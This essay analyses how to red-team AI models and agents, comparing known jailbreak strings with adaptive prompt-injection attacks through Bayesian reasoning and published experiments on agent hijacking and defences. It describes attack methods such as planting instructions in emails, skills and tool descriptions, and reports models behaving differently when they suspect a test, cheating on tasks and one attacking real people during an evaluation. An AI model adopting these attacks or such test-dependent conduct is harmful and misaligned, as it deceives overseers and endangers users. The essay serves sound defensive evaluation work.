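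Employees have been short of time too. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, which cited eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given both staff and outside groups just days to test its models. OpenAI had given GPT-4's testers six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who said the company should be "more cautious, not less" as its models became more powerful. If staff and outside groups were both rushed, lack of time alone can't explain why one found something the other missed.

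Outsiders also tend to start late. Until recently, they often tested the final version shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), much like the Chinese red-teamers who started after the software was built. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is preparing to do such work itself, but the other sources also report late testing. OpenAI announced a pilot of this kind in November 2026, though researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that it fell far short of what the company had promised.

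### Staying on the developer's good side

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that companies give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Chan thought the short tests, limited access and expensive benchmarks all resulted from this dependence.

A tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to tone down a report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this incentive and says that close relationships with a developer's staff can have the same effect. It suggests cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator can't take a job with the developer. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators disclose their financial ties and any contract terms that limit what they can publish. These concerns are reasonable, but an outsider would find it hard to show that anyone had softened a particular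 report.

Employees depend on the developer even more, since it pays their whole salary. A security firm with ten clients can afford to lose one, but a small research group that needs early access to three companies' models may be less free than its formal independence suggests.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes some of the company's terms for outside assessors. These terms cover evaluations before launch, and its contracts for red-teaming may differ. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. This removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, but assessors may still want to be invited to test the next model.

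Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is to protect confidential information and check the facts. One contract excerpt treats the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential. Another allows researchers to publish noncommercial work without approval if the results come from a publicly released version. Under that contract, a researcher who finds a flaw before launch and can't get approval may have to wait for the public release and reproduce the flaw in that version before publishing.

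METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have published reports after OpenAI's review, so the terms don't prevent outsiders from publishing. But readers can't tell whether the review changed anything important. A developer could address this by letting assessors publish the number of passages it asked them to remove, without revealing the contents.

### Getting a finding fixed

Insiders have a clear advantage once they have found a problem, because they can help fix it. Several of the Chinese employees proposed fixes as part of their ordinary work. One wrote reports suggesting improvements to the departments concerned, and another showed colleagues where and how to make repairs. An outsider who writes an equally good report may never learn whether anyone acted on it.

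OpenAI did respond publicly to outside assessors' recommendations in at least one case. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff trained the model to be dangerous so they could estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This account comes from OpenAI itself.

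A published response like this would also help internal testers, because a manager who wanted the defenders to win would have to explain why a finding went unfixed. Two university researchers interviewed in China said red-teamers in their position often took findings directly to regulators, while companies generally tried to avoid regulators' attention.

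## How much one attack can tell about a system

Suppose a contractor has only a few days to test a shop's refund assistant. The contractor starts by pasting in a famous jailbreak, and the assistant refuses. The more often the same text would have failed against a badly protected assistant, the less this refusal should reassure the shop.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the result of one attack should change the shop's view of its assistant. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that assistants are either weak or sound, and the shop thinks its own is equally likely to be either. A known string works on 5% of weak systems and 1% of sound ones. A fitted attack, which a tester builds for this assistant by using its rules or adjusting to its safeguards, works on 80% of weak systems and 10% of sound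 ones.

Because the two kinds are equally likely at the start, the chance that the assistant is weak after an attack has failed is

P(fails on a weak system) / [P(fails on a weak system) + P(fails on a sound system)].

For the known string this is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or 49%. For the fitted attack it is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90), or 18%.

| | Known string | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of weakness before the test | 50% | 50% |
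| Chance of weakness if the attack fails | 49% | 18% |
| Chance of weakness if the attack succeeds | 83% | 89% |
| How often the attack succeeds overall | 3% | 45% |

Testers learn almost as much when a known attack string succeeds as when an attack fitted to the system does. But a known string succeeds only three times in 100, and testers learn almost nothing from the other 97 attempts.

The shop could try more known strings, but with these numbers, 37 would have to fail independently to match one failed fitted attack. Many published jailbreaks are variations on the same few ideas, so a filter that stops one will often stop others like it. Kaur gives a rough correction for such families of strings. If each family has 25 strings whose results are only slightly correlated (0.1), 100 strings provide about as much evidence as 29 independent ones, and the shop would need about 125 strings instead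 of 37.

Kaur shows that an attack's value as a test depends on the difference between its success rates on weak and sound systems, so a high success rate alone doesn't make it a good test. If an attack works on 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, a success raises the chance that the system is weak from 50% to only 51%.

An attack fitted to a system must also be competent for its failure to mean much. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to resist prompt injection, describes a test using a program designed to improve its attacks by trial and error. The program got no signal about which attempts were better, so it couldn't learn from them. The researchers rightly did not count its failure as evidence that their defence was strong.

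Kaur recommends checking a testing method by trying it on a system with a known weakness. The shop already has such a system in build 1, which accepts whatever delivery date a customer claims. If a contractor spends two days on build 1 and misses that flaw, the same contractor's failure to break build 3 should not reassure anyone. Kaur says few AI laboratories report such a check. Kaur also warns against counting messages as separate tests, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last, has run only one trial.

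### Safeguards built around old attacks

Once someone publishes an attack string, developers can train a model to refuse it or a filter to block it. The string then fails on weak systems too. If its success rate on weak systems drops from 5% to 1%, the same as on sound ones, a tester who gave a system a 50% chance of being weak should still give it 50% after the string fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some trained the model on examples of attacks. Others used a separate detector, typically a small model trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence broke most of the 12. Many of the attacks that got past the detectors didn't look harmful or openly contradict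 the user, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of innocent text.

In most uses of machine learning, a system that has learned its training examples too closely still benefits somewhat from them. Nasr and colleagues argue that defenders can't rely on this in security, because attackers look for whatever the examples left out. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that tests with fixed attacks overestimate how well defences work.

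Developers seem to have done more than teach models to recognise old attack texts. Red-teamers at Britain's AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. The red-teamers could measure that progress because they kept searching until something worked, whereas an old string that failed on both generations would have shown no change.

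### What a general text cannot reach

A jailbreak spreads because it works on many systems, so it usually can't depend on a particular shop's 30-day refund rule or payment tool. Most jailbreaks are written to get the model to write something forbidden. There is therefore little reason to expect one to work more often on assistants that pay refunds they shouldn't than on assistants that handle refunds correctly.

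Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to safety. A large model may understand instructions written in an unusual encoding that a small model can't decode. The small model then fails to obey because it lacks the ability, and it might obey the same request in plain English.

Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement refund when the airline's rules didn't allow it, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The passenger hadn't used a jailbreak. In a discussion of the case published by Scale AI, Dani Gorman proposed testing such a chatbot by trying to obtain refunds, discounts and loyalty points. Scale AI sells red-teaming to businesses and so has an interest in recommending such tests, but a list of famous jailbreaks would probably have missed the problem.

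Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests, used as standard test prompts, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. Good results on the test prompts are therefore weak evidence of how a system will behave with ordinary customers. They may be better evidence of how it will handle deliberate attackers, whose messages could be closer to the test prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

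### Attacks that look like tests

A model may also recognise a familiar attack as a test and so behave differently. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied two families of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On well-known sets of harmful requests, the models wrote that they might be in a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the set.

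The researchers then looked for the neurons, or small computing units inside the model, whose activity differed most between sentences that voiced this suspicion and other sentences. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level, the models almost stopped mentioning tests. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, but the written suspicion explained only 4% to 10% of that drop. Refusals fell even in runs where the model had never mentioned a test. About half of the drop arose because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. Counting suspicious remarks is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a test inflates a model's refusals.

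A model may recognize a test without saying so. In tests by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS. Anthropic has since looked for such awareness inside its models. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) cites these figures from Anthropic's system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and complains that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such estimates, readers can't use the 43% figure to adjust the other results.

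The effect can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

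This matters for known strings because a model that recognises a famous jailbreak can easily guess that somebody is testing whether it will refuse. If OpenAI's finding also applies to chatbots, models may look best on tests that use known strings.

A small experiment points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning a test has little effect, but the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

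Bad behaviour is informative even if the model suspects a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who weren't involved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A known attack string that succeeds should also count as important evidence, since a model that misbehaves when it might be in a test could well misbehave when it isn't.

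### New, adaptive, subtle and deployment-specific

An attack can avoid the problems of known strings by being new, adaptive, subtle or specific to a deployment. It can have any one of these properties without the other three.

| Property | An attack on the refund assistant | Why it lacks the other three |
|---|---|---|
| New | A tester invents a code that nobody has published and uses it to ask for a poem | The tester sends it once, it looks bizarre, and it would be the same for any chatbot |
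| Adaptive | A tester goes through published role-play jailbreaks, choosing the next one by which words the filter has just blocked | Every text is old and obviously an attack, and none mentions the shop |
| Subtle | A customer copies a polite complaint from a consumer forum, which asks the assistant to confirm that the shop was at fault | The text is old, the customer sends it once, and it would suit any shop |
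| Deployment-specific | A tester pastes in a message that a former customer posted online, ordering the shop's payment tool by name to pay out £50 | The text is old, the tester doesn't change it, and nobody would mistake it for an ordinary request |

Each property deals with a different problem. A new attack can get past a filter trained on old ones. A deployment-specific attack reaches the tools and rules that a general one misses, and a subtle attack is less likely to look like a test. Adapting an attack helps a tester get around safeguards they haven't been told about. The shop mainly needs deployment-specific attacks when it raises its automatic refund limit to £100, and adaptive ones if it replaces the filter.

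Novelty is probably overrated. The split order was the contractors' best find, but customers had been splitting orders for years before the shop had an AI system. The two returns clerks also didn't need to adapt the trick if it worked the first time. The trick was valuable because it was subtle and specific to the deployment. But a brand-new code is useless as a test if the model can't read it.

The message naming the payment tool is a known string that is also specific to the shop's deployment. The shop should try it right away, because anyone who finds the post can paste it into the chat window.

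### Simple attackers, costly tests and single failures

One objection to fitted attacks is that real attackers rarely go to so much trouble. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 phishing pages (fake web pages used to steal passwords) that had fooled an AI detector. The pages relied on simple tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computer-generated strings do. If the shop's most likely attacker is a teenager with a copied prompt, replaying copied prompts is a realistic test.

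That is a good reason to try them, but a simple attack is not always a known one. The phishing tricks depended on knowledge of the field, and splitting an order takes no technical skill. Someone who understands refunds can write an attack tailored to the system in one polite sentence.

Cost is a more serious objection. Nasr and colleagues consider human red-teamers the best source of tailored attacks but acknowledge that large-scale human testing is expensive and that some people are much better at it than others. If one tester breaks build 2 in an hour and another fails to break build 3 in a day, build 3 may be safer, or the second tester may be less skilled. Replaying the same attack strings on both builds avoids this problem.

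Success rates can mislead even when the attacks are standard. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at getting a harmful answer to each request, while the older one had a single try. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

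The judge can distort the comparison too. In an example constructed by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A fixed list of strings doesn't solve this problem.

When attacks are fitted to each build, the shop can keep the procedure the same instead of the attack text. It could give each build to several new testers for two days, with the same limit on attempts and the same person judging the results. Differences between testers would still affect the results, but the shop could see how large those differences were.

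The remaining objection is that a striking failure does not show how often a system fails. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, and describe some red-teaming as an "existence proof" rather than a measurement. Kaur's calculations show how misleading a single failure can be. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of test prompts, and the tester wants to know which. In 520 prompts, the tester would expect about five harmful answers at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. A tester who sees exactly one should conclude that the model probably has the lower rate, by odds of about seven to one if both rates were equally likely at the start.

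But this reasoning applies to failures that occur at random, and attackers choose their requests deliberately. If one split order produces an improper refund, anyone who hears about it can do the same, and such refunds may soon become common. The shop should fix the payment tool even if it doesn't know how often the failure happens, but it would need to know how often the system gives a rude reply to decide how urgently to deal with that problem.

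### What known strings are still good for

Replaying known strings takes little effort, so the shop can run them on every build. Software engineers call this regression testing, and they use it to catch old flaws that have come back. When the AI company updates the model in December, the shop can run its collection overnight, trying each attack several times. If an attack that failed on build 3 now works repeatedly, the update is the likely cause, because the attack hasn't changed.

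The best collection of attacks would include the shop's own past failures as well as famous jailbreaks. The false delivery dates and the split order began as attacks tailored to the shop's system, but once the testers have written them down, anyone on the staff can replay them. Adding them makes the collection cover the shop's rules and tools, which a list from the internet would not.

Replaying an old attack word for word can still be falsely reassuring, because engineers may have blocked the wording without fixing the weakness. Kaur notes that attackers have got around refusals by rephrasing a request in the past tense or translating it into another language. The shop should include a few rewordings of each old attack and add new ones from time to time.

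Testers can also use famous jailbreaks to check whether the basic protections are switched on. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having despite their weaknesses, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. If a filter stops working after an update, trying a famous jailbreak may reveal the failure within minutes, before the shop pays anyone to build a better attack.

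The shop should report the limits of a clean result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. Kaur calculates that if none of 520 independent test prompts produces a harmful answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers to prompts of that kind is below about one in 174.

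## Experiments that compare known attacks with attacks built for the target

The shop's calculation used invented success rates of 5% for a known string and 80% for a fitted attack. Researchers have measured the real gap by running both kinds of attack on the same system. Most of these experiments involve prompt injection against AI agents. A program can check whether an agent sent an email or moved money, so the results depend less on opinions about what counts as harmful.

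### The US government's hijacking test

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) described one of the clearest experiments in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. "Agent hijacking" here means a prompt injection that gets an agent to carry out a harmful task. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced.

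CAISI ran the agent in AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated workplaces: Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task. While doing it, the agent reads an email, file or website where an attacker has planted instructions for a harmful task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this particular model, developing them on a random selection of Workspace tasks and testing them on held-out Workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

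Red-teamers who keep rewording an attack until it works on the same ten tasks may end up with wording that works only on those ten. Testing the attack on held-back tasks guards against this common mistake. CAISI's figure comes from tasks the red-teamers hadn't practised on, and a gap of 70 percentage points is too large for a lucky choice of attack to explain.

The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the old attacks much better than the previous version had, so anyone who tested both versions with only those attacks would have been misled into thinking the newer one was fairly safe.

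It's harder to tell why the new attacks did so well. The red-teamers adapted them to this model, but the attacks were also unpublished, so Anthropic couldn't have trained the model to resist them. The red-teamers may also have been more skilled than whoever wrote the old attacks, or spent longer on them. CAISI did not separate these explanations.

### Five goals and 25 attempts

An average success rate can hide which attacks do the most damage. CAISI looked separately at five attack goals, which ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The others were running a malicious script, forwarding a login code, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day.

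The success rate averaged 57% across the five goals but varied widely between them. The malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. Data theft had a low rate, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because a single success could be disastrous.

Suppose attackers can get one refund assistant to send a rude email 90% of the time and to pay out money 10% of the time, while a second assistant sends the email 10% of the time and pays out money 90% of the time. Both average 50%, but the second is less safe for a shop. The average also depends on which goals the tester chooses, since adding three harmless goals would change it even if the assistant stayed the same.

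When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the chance of success must have varied a great deal between cases. For example, the figures would fit if attacks succeeded on 71% of attempts in 80% of cases and never succeeded in the other 20%.

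The relevant success rate depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A customer can paste the same message into the shop's chat window repeatedly, so the rate over many attempts is more realistic. Someone who can plant only one email before the user notices may get only one attempt. Automated attackers may also need to start over several times to develop an attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) therefore counts an attack on a case as successful if any of N separate attempts to develop and run one succeeds.

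### Fit to the model and fit to the task

CAISI next tried the attacks written for Workspace in Travel, Slack and Banking, and they worked there too. Older attacks had mostly failed even in Workspace, so in this test, tailoring an attack to the model mattered more than tailoring it to the setting.

This weakens the case for deployment-specific attacks. An attacker who has never seen the shop's assistant could practise on another product that uses the same model, then reuse whatever worked. The shop should also take it seriously when someone hijacks another company's assistant built on that model, even if that company is in a different business.

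The result has limits. The four workplaces belong to one test framework, so they probably resemble each other more than four real companies' systems would. The harmful task also has to use tools the agent has. Some failures, such as the split order, don't involve hijacking.

How closely an attack relates to the user's task can also make a large difference, even when the attack isn't adapted to the model. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared planted instructions unrelated to the user's request with ones that changed only part of the correct result. For example, when a user asked a banking agent to set up a regular payment, an unrelated instruction was to change the user's password. The closer ones were to schedule the payment a day late or raise the amount from 50 to 51.

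The researchers fixed all the attacks in advance and made three attempts per case on each of seven models. When the models answered questions or summarised documents, unrelated attacks succeeded in 0.3% to 15.5% of cases, depending on the model, while attacks that aimed for a slightly wrong answer succeeded in 9.6% to 51.3%. For every model, one attempt at a slightly wrong answer succeeded more often than three unrelated attacks. The pattern also held for agents in AgentDojo, where 2.3% of unrelated attacks and 32.4% of those aiming for a small error succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

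This is good evidence for testing with subtle attacks, but many of the successful ones would do little damage. A payment that is off by one is much less serious than a stolen password. When the researchers required the altered result to be harmful as well as close to the task, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in AgentDojo fell to 5.7%. The two kinds of attack also had different goals, so Gong and colleagues do not claim that staying close to the task would work better for a thief who wants the password.

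### Twelve defences against attackers who revise

CAISI tested one model with attacks written by people. In an October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, mainly with automated attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The attackers all followed the same loop. They proposed one or more texts, ran them against the defended system and scored the results. They then kept the most promising texts and used the results to propose new ones. In the search program, one language model wrote the texts and another graded each result from 1 to 10. This scale let the program distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, which a pass or fail grade would not have done.

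The researchers also ran the search program on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 queries for each. The results for GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, show that testing with a known attack can reveal little about a model's weaknesses.

| Defence around GPT-5 Mini | Success of the known attack | Success of the search program | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
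| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Repeating the user's request | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| Detector (PIGuard) | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Detector (PromptGuard) | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Detector (Model Armor) | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| Comparing two runs of the agent (MELON) | 0% | 71% | 66% |

A tester with only the known attack would have given perfect scores to the undefended model and all six defended versions. The search program broke all of them, and its results suggested that some defences were better than others. Those differences may not hold for other models. Spotlighting appeared to help GPT-5 Mini, but against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the search succeeded 99% of the time with spotlighting and 100% without it.

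A low attack success rate can be misleading, because a detector can easily achieve one by blocking legitimate use too. PIGuard was among the hardest defences to beat, but with it GPT-5 Mini completed only 54% of its ordinary tasks (last column).

Automated attackers can also exploit the way they are scored. Against one defence, the attacking program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score didn't show whether the defence worked. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure that they hadn't just exploited the scoring.

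### People compared with automated attackers

More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, see whether an attack had worked and revise it. Nasr and colleagues had results from both the contestants and the search program for 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on each combination, while the program succeeded on 20 (69%).

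The contestants broke every case the program broke, plus nine more, which shows that they added something. But this compares a crowd with a single run of one program. If each person had only a 10% chance of breaking a case, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 people working independently would break it.

Individual results were much closer. Only three contestants tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the program, which beat the other two. The researchers expect that several independent runs would have helped the program considerably, because its results varied a lot from run to run. People also put more effort into some cases than others, so even the individual comparison is rough.

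By July 2026, a trained automated attacker had outperformed human red-teamers on one set of tasks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that learned to attack by playing against other models. Training rewarded it for successful attacks and rewarded its opponents for resisting them and finishing their work. The researchers tested it on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, which differed from those in its training. The older GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without feedback, roughly matched the human red-teamers. The GPT-Red model succeeded in far more scenarios than either.

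OpenAI was testing its own attacker, and GPT-Red's higher total doesn't mean that it found everything the human testers did. A company that replaced its human testers because of this result could miss attacks that only people think of. To check, it would need to know which scenarios GPT-Red broke and which the human testers broke, as in the comparison of the 29 cases.

### Revising an attack or just trying again

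An adaptive attacker usually gets many attempts, while a known attack is often tried only once, so some of the adaptive attacker's extra success might come from the additional attempts alone.

This can be checked against a large experiment on browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections that had appeared on real websites, picked 1,024 tasks, and tried the original injection for each on seven agents. Whenever an injection failed, a program rewrote it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total.

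| Model behind the agent | Original injection | After revision | After revision, when the agent had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The researchers did not replay the original injections 64 times, but a simple calculation gives the highest success rate that repetition could have reached. If every task had the same 0.49% chance of success on each attempt, 64 independent attempts on GPT-5.5 would succeed at least once about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9951^64 ≈ 0.27). Unequal chances across tasks would lower this figure. The same calculation gives about 32% for Kimi K2. Revising the injections achieved 65% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi K2, so repetition cannot explain most of the gain for either model.

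The last column also supports CAISI's advice to look at each goal separately. Claude Sonnet 5 was much better at resisting attacks that required changing something, such as a file, than attacks that only required a misleading answer. Kimi K2 was poor at resisting both.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested the value of feedback more directly. They gave an attacking model the same number of queries in two conditions, one where it made each attempt independently and one where it could see how earlier attempts had gone. The attacker succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Because the attacker and the number of queries were the same in both conditions, this is the clearest evidence in this section that adaptation itself makes attacks more successful.

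Comparisons can also mislead when the two kinds of attack are tested on different cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports success rates of up to 50% for adaptive attacks on defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. But it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save money, the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a "vulnerable subset", so some of the difference could come from the choice of cases.

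### Searching through an agent's tools and data

An attacker can change where an agent encounters an instruction as well as how it is worded. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced DTAP-RED, an automated attacker that searches for weak points across a whole agent. It works in simulated copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack.

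DTAP-RED starts with a harmful goal and a program that checks whether the agent has achieved it. It can plant text in the user's request, a tool's description, the data the agent reads, or a "skill" (instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of work). It can also spread an attack over several places so that each piece looks harmless alone. If the attack fails, another model determines whether the agent never saw the planted text or saw it and refused. DTAP-RED then moves or rewrites the text.

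Almost all the agents refused when asked directly to carry out the harmful goals. Attacks planted by a third party and improved by DTAP-RED succeeded 17.7% to 55.7% of the time across eight combinations of model and agent software. This isn't a comparison of adaptive attacks with known ones, because a plain request is hardly an attack.

They also do not show how well DTAP-RED does against an agent it has studied. It developed the attacks on an agent that used GPT-5.1, revising each attack at most ten times. The researchers selected some of the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged on the eight other combinations. The results therefore show that attacks built for one agent often work on others, as CAISI found for different workplaces.

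The setting still affected success rates in ways that a test of the model alone could not have detected. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's agent software, attacks planted in skills succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for those planted in the surrounding data. The success rate of third-party attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 46.7% in OpenAI's software to 35.6% in a different agent program, OpenClaw.

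Some agents carried out the harmful action and then wrote a refusal. If the shop's testers read only the assistant's replies, they might record that the safeguards had worked even though the money was already gone.

### Stronger attackers on late-2026 models

By autumn 2026, well-known attacks had almost stopped working on some models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

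The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. It had up to 320 queries for each of 100 invented cases. The table shows how many cases each target resisted for the first 150 queries, for each model that ran the attack.

| Attacking model | Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
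|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13% | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3% | 34% | 87% |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly secure against three of the four attackers. When it attacked itself, it withstood the attack in 87% of cases through 150 queries but in only 66% through the full 320.

The researchers also gave the attackers a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was both attacker and target, the target resisted 91% of cases without the library and 73% with it. When Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger attacker, was used against the same target, the library barely changed the share resisted, from 35% to 34%. But when Argon started with an empty library and added each success as it went, the target resisted only 5% of cases. Lessons from one case evidently helped with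 the next, even though the tasks were unrelated. This is consistent with CAISI's finding that tailoring an attack to the model matters more than tailoring it to the setting.

These results probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model has less reason to refuse than harmful ones. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash, they switched on Google's outside safeguards and used a less capable attacking model. Their attacker succeeded in six cases within 25 queries, while an existing adaptive attack succeeded in two.

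### When adapting the attack doesn't help

Adapting an attack works best when the defence relies on how a model responds to text, because different text may get a different response. A rule enforced by ordinary software, like the date check in the shop's payment tool, doesn't have this weakness.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested a cheap automated attacker against five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks. The attacker got past four of them, raising the attack success rate against PIGuard, for example, from zero to 28%. The fifth, Progent, held up; it checks an agent's actions against a written set of permissions.

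*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested Progent, with a similar result. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the defence and 4.2% of the time with it. An adaptive attack written by hand did no better against the defence, succeeding 2.6% of the time. One failed attack is weak evidence of security, but Progent also held up against AutoDojo's automated search.

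With this protection, the agent completed 28.5% of ordinary tasks in the simulated office, down from 56.3%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the language model. Nasr and colleagues left out related defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. These defences would have guaranteed that the attack failed in most of the study's cases, but they suit only some tasks. The 12 defences in the study are therefore not a fair sample of what a developer could try.

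### The same attacker with and without inside knowledge

None of these experiments compares a company's own staff with outsiders. CAISI and the UK institute were outsiders to Anthropic, but no Anthropic team tried to hijack the same agent in the same amount of time. Google and OpenAI attacked their own models without giving an outside team the same tools and number of queries. The large gap between known and adaptive attacks is a reason to test with adaptive ones, whoever carries them out.

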